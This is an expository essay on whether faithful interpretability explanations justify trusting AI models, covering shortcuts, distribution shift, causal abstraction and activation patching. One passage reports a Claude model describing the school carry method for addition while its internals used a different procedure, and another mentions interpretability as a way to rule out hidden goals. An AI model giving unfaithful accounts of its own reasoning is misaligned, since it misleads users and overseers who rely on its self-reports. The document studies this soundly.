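# When correct understanding of a model fails to license trust in it

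## Three claims an explanation may be asked to support

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI model gets from its inputs to its outputs. It produces explanations, such as a map of the image regions that drove a diagnosis or a description of the steps a language model takes to answer a question. Some researchers want these explanations for their own sake, but hospitals, banks, regulators and AI companies mostly want them to help decide whether to rely on a model.

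Someone deciding whether to trust a model may ask an explanation to support three claims. The first is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the model computes. The second is that the mechanism it reveals is acceptable for the purpose at hand. The third is that the model's behavior will generalize to untested inputs. People often take evidence for one claim as evidence for all three, because a clear account of how something works tends to be reassuring. But each claim depends on a different kind of fact. Faithfulness depends on the model, acceptability on a standard for the model's use, and generalization on both the model and the inputs it later receives.

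### Models, data and shortcuts

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) defines a machine-learning model as a function that maps inputs to outputs using parameters learned from training data. The input might be the brightness of every point in an X-ray, and the output "positive" or "negative". The parameters, or weights, are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little over many examples to improve the outputs. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a language model learns this way arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

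A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes them as a function of both the inputs and the parameters, so they change with each new input even when the parameters stay fixed. A model's mechanism is the set of internal features and steps that turn an input into an output. Much of interpretability consists of reading or altering activations to identify that mechanism.

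Developers normally hold back some of their examples as test data, which they don't use to set the weights. A good score on test data is evidence that the model has done more than memorize its training examples. But test data usually come from the same source as training data, so the score is much weaker evidence of how the model will perform on inputs from elsewhere. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are called in-distribution, inputs of a different kind are called out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two is called distribution shift. In medicine, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes the risk as a mismatch between the people whose data were used to develop a diagnostic measure and the population it is meant to benefit.

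*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% were less accurate on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 81% includes declines of any size, so many may have been mild.

Training favors any pattern that predicts the answers, regardless of why it predicts them, and this often causes trouble. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) retells a standard example. Photographers tend to find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can separate the two animals fairly well by the color of the background. But when it is given a photo of a cow on sand, it labels the cow a camel. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts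 the right answer in the training data for reasons unconnected with the task.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. People had tended to blur the two. An explanation can have either one without the other, since faithfulness depends on the model and plausibility on the audience.

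Anthropic traced how one of its Claude language models adds 36 and 59. It found two computations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. The answer is correct and the explanation is plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful because it describes a procedure that the researchers did not find.

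Methods for inspecting a model's internals can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a technique for turning activations into readable text. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. The descriptions read well, but some mention things that were not in the original text, such as a phrase about a white jacket. That kind of error is easy to catch by checking the text. Invented reasoning would be much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and for confirmation by independent methods.

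An explanation's usefulness to people also shows little about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its verdicts on a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the verdict is correct and random punctuation marks when the verdict is wrong. Users find the punctuation silly, discount those verdicts, and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, since raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

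They also warn against judging explanations against the task's correct answers, since it should be possible to explain a model's mistakes as faithfully as its successes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which concerns the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out before answering, requires a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors relate. It also allows a faithful explanation to show bad reasoning, because the model may have reasoned badly.

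A faithful explanation can show that a model relies on the wrong feature. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing with a colored square in one corner. The square matched the type of clothing at rates of up to 0.95, where chance would be 0.1. Explanations of these classifiers could score as highly faithful because they pointed to the square, which the classifiers were using. In one setting, a classifier trained with outlines of the clothing as guidance relied less on the square. Its explanations shifted to the clothing, where a person would want them, but their measured faithfulness fell. The researchers suggest that the training changed the explanations more than it changed the classifier.

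The harm comes when people mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to provide. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

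Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than require complete faithfulness. Measuring the degree is hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because researchers have to use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

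### Acceptability and generalization

A mechanism is acceptable for a stated use if it meets a standard set from outside the model, such as medical knowledge, law or ethics. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. In one of its examples, a loan applicant's risk score starts at 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which makes 0.8, and the lender refuses the loan. The sum accounts for the whole score, but arithmetic can't settle whether a lender ought to count income in that way.

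Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) offer a starker case in *Justifiability and AI*. They imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors, then reduces a patient's likelihood of fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anybody can understand this rule, and people stop trusting it because they understand it.

Calling a correlation "spurious" often implies a standard of acceptability without stating it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers and found researchers objecting to correlations on four other grounds: that they are irrelevant to the task, that they fail on new data, that a human would not use them, or that they are socially harmful. Only the failure on new data is about generalization. The other three are standards that people apply to the model,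 and a feature can meet one and fail another. Bell and Wang also describe a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense but still useful. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

Generalization needs information of another sort. Shen writes the trustworthiness of a model as a probability, which in slightly simplified notation is

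$$P\big(S(f, T, D) = 1 \mid B\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $T$ the tasks someone wants it to perform, and $D$ the distribution of inputs on which it will perform them. $S$ equals 1 if the model succeeds by the user's criterion, and $B$ is the evidence about its behavior. The notation is useful because it separates $f$ from $D$. Interpretability research can teach people a great deal about $f$, conceivably everything, without teaching them anything about $D$. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a faithful explanation, which describes the model, from reliability, which has its source in the world.

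### Warranted trust and felt confidence

Trust in a model is warranted when the evidence justifies relying on it for a stated use. This differs from feeling confident in the model, which a person can do for poor reasons or none. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can properly trust a machine or only rely on it, but this practical distinction holds either way.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg propose something close to a test of whether trust in a model is warranted. They hold that trusting a model always means trusting it to keep a particular contract, such as diagnosing accurately or not discriminating by race. The trust is warranted if the model's capacity to keep the contract causes it. One could check this by changing that capacity, for instance by handicapping the model, and seeing whether people's trust changes with it.

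Their example is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together because both come from large budgets. But a user whose confidence comes from the interface would stay confident if the model got worse. That trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails the user. They cite a case in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

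Jacovi and Miller set two conditions for trust based on a model's reasoning: the user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match what the user already regards as good reasoning. These correspond roughly to an explanation's faithfulness and acceptability. Neither condition explicitly covers future inputs, although a user could implicitly include them by counting "works the same at every site" as part of good reasoning. Only the separate conditions for trust based on testing explicitly cover future inputs, by requiring the cases in the evaluation to match those on which the user will later depend.

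### An invented example with two hospitals

The following case is invented, and it is deliberately simple, so that nobody can blame the result on a poor explanation. A classifier reads chest X-rays for a lung disease. Engineers have worked out its rule completely: it calls a film positive if and only if a certain marker is on the film. (Bell and Wang discuss a real pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token placed by technicians.)

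At hospital A, where the classifier was trained, the marker is on 95% of positive films and 5% of negative ones. At hospital B it is on half the films of each kind. Suppose each hospital has 1,000 films, 100 of them positive. At hospital A the classifier gets 95 positives and 855 negatives right, an accuracy of 95%. At hospital B it gets 50 positives and 450 negatives right, an accuracy of 50%. The share of flagged patients who have the disease also falls, from 95 of 140 at hospital A to 50 of 500 at hospital B. That is the same one-in-ten rate as among all the patients, so a positive call at hospital B is worthless.

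Another classifier uses a sign in the lung itself instead of the marker. At both hospitals, it flags 80% of positive films (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of negative ones (its specificity), so its accuracy is 80% at each.

The engineers understand both rules completely, and a radiologist would have no trouble saying which one is acceptable. Which of them will be more accurate on the next batch of films? At hospital A the marker rule wins by fifteen points, and at hospital B it loses by thirty. If a fraction $q$ of future films comes from A and the rest from B, the marker rule's accuracy is

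$$0.95q + 0.50(1 - q) = 0.50 + 0.45q,$$

which is above 0.80 only when $q$ is greater than two thirds. The value of $q$ depends on who buys the software and where patients go. It is nowhere in the weights. Test films held back from hospital A would not have exposed the problem either, since the marker rule scores 95% on those as well.

At hospital B, the classifier still calls films positive if and only if they carry the marker, consistent with the explanation, but its accuracy falls to 50%. The explanation can be used to predict that figure without running the classifier, but only when combined with knowledge of how hospital B places its markers.

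Suppose a doctor at hospital B trusts the marker classifier because its explanation is clear. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 50% when it moved from hospital A to hospital B, but its explanation stayed just as clear. The doctor's trust is therefore unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's test.

A classifier can use a medically sound rule and still perform badly. At a hypothetical hospital C, whose old scanner blurs the lung sign on most positive films, the lung-sign classifier would miss most of the positive patients. A classifier can also be accurate when its explanation is wrong. If someone wrongly reported that the lung-sign classifier worked from the outline of the heart, it would still score 80% at hospital B. The most misleading combination may be a marker classifier whose explanation wrongly points to the lung sign, because at hospital A a radiologist would accept the explanation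 and the classifier's accuracy would raise no doubts.

The table sets these cases side by side. "Mechanism acceptable" refers to the mechanism the classifier really has, whatever the explanation attributes to it.

| Case | Explanation faithful | Mechanism acceptable | Accuracy holds on the next films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker rule, correct explanation, next films from A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marker rule, correct explanation, next films from B | Yes | No | No |
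| Lung-sign rule, correct explanation, next films from C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lung-sign rule, explanation wrongly cites the heart, next films from B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marker rule, explanation wrongly cites the lung sign, next films from A | No | No | Yes |

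## Whether an explanation can be a ground for trust

In fields from neuroscience to economics, scientists often train a model to predict something, explain how the model does it, and then treat the explanation as evidence of how the thing itself works. Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, that this last step does not follow from the others, however well the scientists carry them out. Their argument is about discovery, and they largely exempt uses where only the prediction matters, as when a doctor relies on a classifier for correct diagnoses. But part of the argument applies to anyone who relies on a model, and it helps with an older dispute between people who want an explanation before they trust a model and people who would rather see test results.

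### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin write $f$ for the true relation between inputs and outcomes in some phenomenon, $h^*$ for a model trained to approximate it, and $g^*$ for an explanation of the model. The explanation approximates the model, and the model approximates the phenomenon:

$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*.$$

Researchers compare the model's predictions with what happened, and a good record gives them some reason to believe its next prediction. Separately, they compare the explanation with the model, and if the two match closely, they learn what the model computes. But the scientist wants to know the phenomenon's structure, meaning the causes or mechanism that produce the outcomes. Neither comparison involves that structure, because the first checks predictions only against outcomes and the second checks the explanation only against the model. Oh and Jin conclude that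 the two comparisons together cannot establish a claim about structure, even if both come out perfect.

Suppose a machine drops one ball into a bin on the first day, two on the second, and so on. A scientist who can see the bin but not the machine trains a model to predict the total after $n$ days. The model might add up the days, $1 + 2 + \dots + n$, or it might multiply and halve, $n(n+1)/2$. Both methods always give the right total, but a faithful explanation of the multiplying model describes steps that nothing in the machine carries out. A scientist who happened to get the adding model would believe something true about the machine, but Oh and Jin call that luck rather than knowledge, because her evidence would have been just as good if she had got the other model.

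Oh and Jin go slightly too far when they write that credentials which hold equally well when a belief is false cannot justify it when it is true. That principle would also rule out medical tests, which come back positive for some healthy people. A positive test is evidence of illness because sick people get one more often than healthy people do. Reliability is evidence of shared structure in the same weak sense. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate models share the phenomenon's structure, and all 10 predict well, as do 198 of the other 990. A model that predicts well then has about a 5% chance of sharing the structure, up from 1%. But that 5% depends heavily on the figure of 10 in 1,000, which nobody can get from the model or its record. Oh and Jin are therefore right on their main point, that some premise about the phenomenon has to come from elsewhere.

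Oh and Jin discuss a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the marks that label the left and right sides of a film, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Testing there exposed this shortcut, but it would not expose one that worked everywhere researchers could test.

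Suppose sick patients hold themselves differently from healthy ones for the X-ray at every hospital that can supply test data. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs will then make the same predictions and get identical scores, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would separate them, but the data include no such patient. Researchers have to create the case, perhaps by editing signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or look for a ward that positions everybody alike. Either way, they must already know something about the disease or about where the correlation fails.

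Researchers might avoid the problem by building the phenomenon's causal structure into the model, so that a faithful explanation of the model has to describe the phenomenon too. Oh and Jin accept that this can work. But the researchers haven't discovered that structure, because they supplied it themselves. They also usually fix only which parts the model has and how those parts connect, so after training each step may still work differently from the corresponding step in the phenomenon.

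Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can show how a phenomenon might work, but not that it shows how the phenomenon actually works. The explanation can give other researchers a hypothesis to test, but the hypothesis needs outside support before it deserves attention, such as a fit with existing theory, agreement with evidence from better-understood systems, or a feasible experiment. Without this condition, an explanation that cited posture would be enough to make posture a hypothesis about the cause of Covid-19.

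### When only the predictions matter

Oh and Jin concede that a good track record can be enough to justify trusting a model's predictions. A hospital that only wants diagnoses can therefore ignore most of their argument. If posture indicated the disease in every patient the hospital would ever see, the posture-reading model would be as useful to it as the lung-reading one.

Researchers can't test next year's patients. They can show that posture has predicted the disease everywhere so far, but a new rule for positioning patients could suddenly end that correlation. The hospital doesn't need to know how the disease works, but it does need to know which of two models with identical records will keep working, and it can't tell that from the records.

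Reliabilists nevertheless think that records, properly understood, are the right thing to look at. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this view to computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning.

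People who think trust doesn't require an explanation find their best case in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. For decades, surgeons performed radical mastectomies based on a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. Anyone who insisted on a mechanism would have refused the aspirin and accepted the surgery. The philosopher Alex John London applies this lesson to AI, and *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) sets out and criticizes his view. London thinks regulators should judge a medical model as they judge a drug, preferably by a randomized trial, and should not object to its opacity once it has passed.

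Grote replies that trial results for models generalize less well than those for drugs. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, its results often carry over to ordinary practice, but a model's performance can change at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists in development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. This doesn't refute London, who also wants models tested across varied settings and a clear statement of which uses a model has passed testing for. But it means that a trial of a model supports a narrower conclusion than the comparison with aspirin suggests.

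Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases. A track record is only one sign of it. Others include sound data handling, expert involvement, a fit with established science, and scrutiny by other researchers. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, since the laws of optics guided their construction and a trained community checks what users report seeing.

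Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 for area under the curve on about 1,850 photos. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not just memorization. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the network has no connection to what is known about crime. In Durán's view, accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reliability.

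That verdict seems right, but it is easier to reach here than in most cases. The network receives only a face, so critics can object to any use it makes of the face without knowing the details. A chest X-ray shows lungs, posture and side markers. Medical knowledge supports a classifier that relies on the lungs and counts against one that relies on the markers, so someone has to find out which of these the hospital's classifier uses. Durán's standard therefore seems to create a need for explanations in cases like the X-ray. Grote also objects that reliabilists of this kind have not said how to measure their signs of reliability or how much of each is enough.

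### Running the model or reading it

Shen makes the most direct case against relying on explanations. Like Jacovi and Miller, Shen holds a "contractual" account, on which trusting a model means trusting it to keep a particular contract. To judge whether it will, a person gathers what Shen calls behavior certificates, which pair evidence with a conclusion about behavior. For example, the evidence might be that a model misclassified a rotated copy of an image it had classified correctly, and the conclusion that it will probably misclassify other rotated images. Shen grades certificates on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether it bears on the contract, and whether people can understand it.

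Shen then ranks four levels of access to a model. At the lowest, people don't know that the model exists. At the second, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At the third, they can run it whenever they like on any input, and at the highest they can also see how it works. Shen argues that the third level is sufficient for evaluating trust, because anyone who has it can measure performance on any task and any data. If so, interpretability is not necessary. It is also not sufficient on many real problems, since people who can read a complicated program still make mistakes about what it will do. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning to readers about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

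The argument is sound, but "any data" means any data that the tester has. A 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{784}$ possible versions, and a model that fails on a rare kind of input can pass tests for years if no tester tries that kind. Shen recognizes this and distinguishes estimation, in which testers have samples from the situation they care about, from inference, in which they have to reason from other evidence. Being able to run the model settles whether to trust it only for estimation. Trust in how a model will behave next year, or in a setting where it has never been used, always depends partly on inference.

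Shen also gives interpretability a larger role than the paper's title suggests. An explanation can reveal a weakness before anyone has collected data to demonstrate it. For example, researchers found that one image classifier recognized chocolate sauce partly by the presence of a spoon, so one can predict that it will do badly on sauce without spoons and on spoons without sauce. Shen thinks explanations are better at supporting such predictions of failure than at showing that a model will do well. One bad step is enough to make a model fail on some inputs, whereas success requires every step to work.

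### Models simple enough to read

Many explanations are post hoc, meaning that they come from a separate method applied to a finished model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prefers models that people can understand directly. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people are affected.

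A simple model can also agree with the model it is meant to explain while using a different method. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model used race, and accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a simple model can use race to approximate a score that doesn't use it.

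Rudin argues that on data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, complex models often have little or no advantage in accuracy, which is the usual reason given for using them. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more by using interpretable results to find errors in the data. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

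Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Where a short list of rules is as accurate as the black box, it is hard to see what a court gains from using the black box.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations meant to reproduce a model's whole behavior, not to more limited statements. For example, it can be exactly true that moving a side marker from one X-ray to another changes the output. Grote also doubts that very simple models are adequate for medical imaging, where nearly all recent advances have come from deep learning. Grote prefers hybrids that combine a deep network with parts a radiologist can follow.

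More basically, an interpretable model solves only the problem of faithfulness. Like the marker rule at hospital B, the three rules will make more mistakes in another county where the police arrest young men less often, yet be just as easy to read. Readability may even make the mistakes harder to catch. Shen cites experiments in which people were less able to correct a model's errors when they could see how it worked, apparently because they felt they understood it.

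### Explanations for one patient

Critics of explanations for medical models focus on doctors' decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in these decisions. A developer who looks at thousands of heat maps may notice that many highlight the corner of the film, but a doctor looking at one map can't tell whether it is accurate. Even an accurate map shows clinicians, as Grote puts it, "where to look but not what to see". If it highlights a region that doctors normally ignore, the model may have found an unknown sign of disease or may be responding to a smudge. Ghassemi and colleagues want hospitals to rely instead on thorough testing across many different populations.

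Explanation methods have improved since 2021, but in 2026 *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still listed instability, limited fidelity to the model and too little clinical validation among their weaknesses.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) answers that an explanation need not reproduce the model's exact reasoning to give doctors a working sense of what the system does, make doctor and system more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy is the most promising because a trial could confirm it, but the trial would then be the hospital's reason for using the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's system, which highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, would also pass such a trial. Defenders of explanations can therefore win this argument only by applying the reliabilists'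 standard to the doctor and the software as a pair.

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) find limits in both approaches and propose "institutional explanations". This seems a sensible division of labor, since a hospital can examine how a model works across thousands of cases, unlike a doctor with ten minutes per patient.

### What a mechanism adds about untested cases

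None of this answers the best argument for wanting an explanation, which is that knowing how a system works can give a user reason to trust it on untested cases. Suppose two calculators have each passed the same 10,000 test sums. One looks up its answers in a stored table of those sums, and the other adds digit by digit and carries. A user who opened them up would expect the first to fail on a new sum and the second to succeed. More testing on the same 10,000 sums could not have given the user this reason to trust the second calculator.

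Oh and Jin's own example supports this point. They show that no test on the available patients can distinguish the model that relies on posture from the one that relies on the lungs. A faithful explanation could distinguish them at once, and a radiologist would know which to prefer.

Still, it takes more than a faithful explanation to get from "this is how the model handled the cases we studied" to "it will be right about the next ones". The inference needs three further premises:

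- The mechanism stays in use. A calculator might carry digits for numbers of up to eight digits and do something else for longer ones. An explanation drawn from short sums would be faithful for short sums only.
- Nothing else takes over. The mechanism may keep running while another part of the model overrules it. A classifier could read the lungs correctly on every film and still give the wrong answer whenever a side marker is present, because the marker counts for more.
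- The world keeps the relation that the mechanism exploits. A classifier that reads a sign in the lung depends on that sign's continuing to accompany the disease and to show up on the film.

If a model makes an error on a new input, at least one of these premises has failed for that input. The chance of an error therefore can't exceed the sum of three other chances:

$$P(\text{error}) \le P(\text{mechanism not used}) + P(\text{used but overruled}) + P(\text{relation fails}).$$

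Suppose a classifier diagnoses from a lung sign. At a new hospital, it doesn't use its usual mechanism on 2% of films, something overrides the mechanism on another 3%, and the sign points to the wrong diagnosis on 20%. The classifier is then wrong on at most 25% of the films. This bound holds only if all three percentages describe the new hospital. If the engineers measured the first two at the old hospital, they are assuming those rates hold at the new one, which is part of what they wanted to show.

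Splitting the error up like this can replace one hard question with two easier ones. To learn whether the model still follows its mechanism, engineers can compare its outputs with what the mechanism predicts on a few thousand films from the new hospital, with no need for diagnoses. To learn whether the lung sign still goes with the disease, they may not need the model at all, because radiologists may already have studied that sign on that type of scanner. An explanation makes this split possible, and I know of no way to get it from a track record alone.

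The argument works best where the world can't change. Addition is the same in every hospital, so someone who trusts the carrying procedure can take the last premise for granted and only has to worry about the calculator. In medicine, that premise requires real knowledge. Doctors have reason to expect pneumonia to come with a shadow on the lung in a new city, because the disease causes the shadow, but they have no such reason to expect a technician's habit with markers to accompany the disease there. That causal claim is about the structure of the phenomenon, however, and Oh and Jin showed that nobody can get such a claim from a reliable model and a faithful explanation. To that extent, their argument applies in hospitals as well as laboratories.

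With language models, the premise that no other mechanism takes over is often the hardest to support. Researchers can test this, and whether the explained mechanism stays in use, by predicting a model's behavior on new inputs before they run it. But if a component was inactive on every input they studied, their explanation will omit it, even if the explanation is faithful on those inputs. AI companies that hope to use interpretability to rule out hidden goals need evidence about such components.

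## Testing whether an explanation is faithful, and on which inputs

Statements such as "this part of the model stores the landmark's location" or "the model adds digit by digit" are claims about cause and effect inside the model. Researchers test such claims with interventions, in which they change something inside the running model and see what happens to the output. A passed test is evidence about the inputs and changes the researchers tried, and some tests are surprisingly easy to pass.

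### Removing a component and swapping its activations

Ablation removes or neutralizes a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero. If a model can then no longer correctly output which city a landmark is in, its answer depended on that component, but ablation doesn't show how. A component that always holds the same number carries no information about landmarks, yet zeroing it can ruin the answer because later parts of the model depend on that number.

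Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a study in which normally idle parts of a language model took over the function of a part that researchers had removed. Results also vary with how researchers neutralize the component, and can differ between familiar and new inputs.

Activation patching, also called activation swapping, leaves a component in place but replaces its activation with one from another input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation substituted. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are. This test is more specific than ablation because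 the output changes to a particular answer that the researcher could predict.

### Comparing the model with an algorithm

An interchange intervention is a swap with a written-down algorithm to check it against. Researchers propose an algorithm that the model might follow and say where in the model each of its intermediate results sits. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and in the model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

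$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's}}{\text{all swaps tried}}.$$

When the algorithm and the model match under every intervention in the agreed set, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the model. It is a simpler description that stays correct both when the model runs normally and under those interventions.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task small enough to work through by hand. The input is two pairs of binary digits. The answer is "yes" if the digits match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), then answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

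Two models both get all 16 possible inputs right. The stepwise model stores $B_1$ and $B_2$ and compares them. The direct model also has two internal units. Unit $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing in the model uses it. Unit $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from the four digits, and the model outputs $D_2$.

For example, if the original input is 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The donor input is 1, 0, 1, 1, whose first pair doesn't match. If $B_1$ gets its value from the donor, the algorithm has two mismatched pairs and answers "yes". The stepwise model does the same. The direct model still answers "no" when $D_1$ is swapped.

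There are 256 combinations of original and donor inputs. In 128 of them, the two inputs have the same value of $B_1$, so the algorithm predicts no change, and the direct model's answer indeed stays the same. In the other 128, the algorithm predicts a changed answer, but the direct model's answer still stays the same. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100% for the stepwise model and 50% for the direct one.

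Someone who only looked for information about the first pair would find it perfectly recorded in both models, and could not tell that the direct model doesn't use it. The 50% is also easy to misread, because a unit that does nothing would score the same. Counting only the swaps that should change the answer gives 100% and 0%, which is a fairer comparison.

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, so researchers use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations so that swapping values along some of the new axes has the effect the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that one network trained on a richer version of the pairs task followed the two-step algorithm, but that this was visible only after a rotation. However, the search optimizes only for producing the right output, so it can find directions that the model doesn't normally use.

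### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network that does nothing except return its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold $x$, $0$ and $x$, and its output is

$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input.

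Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and swaps in the value from an input of 5 along a direction made of equal parts of the first and second hidden units. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the original input and (5, 0, 5) for the donor. The swap has to raise the sum of the first two units from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had swapped the third unit, even though the third unit still holds 1. The swap took its information from the first unit, which the output ignores, and changed the output through the second unit, which the network itself never uses.

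Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John hands over some milk, and the sentence breaks off just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The model has to keep track of which name came first. Earlier work had found this information in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, but had found no significant contribution from a nearby block called an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to fit a direction in each place, then tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

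The MLP layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space cannot affect anything later. A simple check is to remove the ineffective part of the fitted direction and swap again. For the residual stream, the part removed was the one that the main name-copying attention heads cannot read. (Attention heads move information between positions in a text.) In the table, a preference reduction of 100% means that the model on average no longer favors the right name, and a negative figure means that it favors the right name more than before.

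| What was swapped | Preference for the right name reduced by | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Fitted direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Fitted direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

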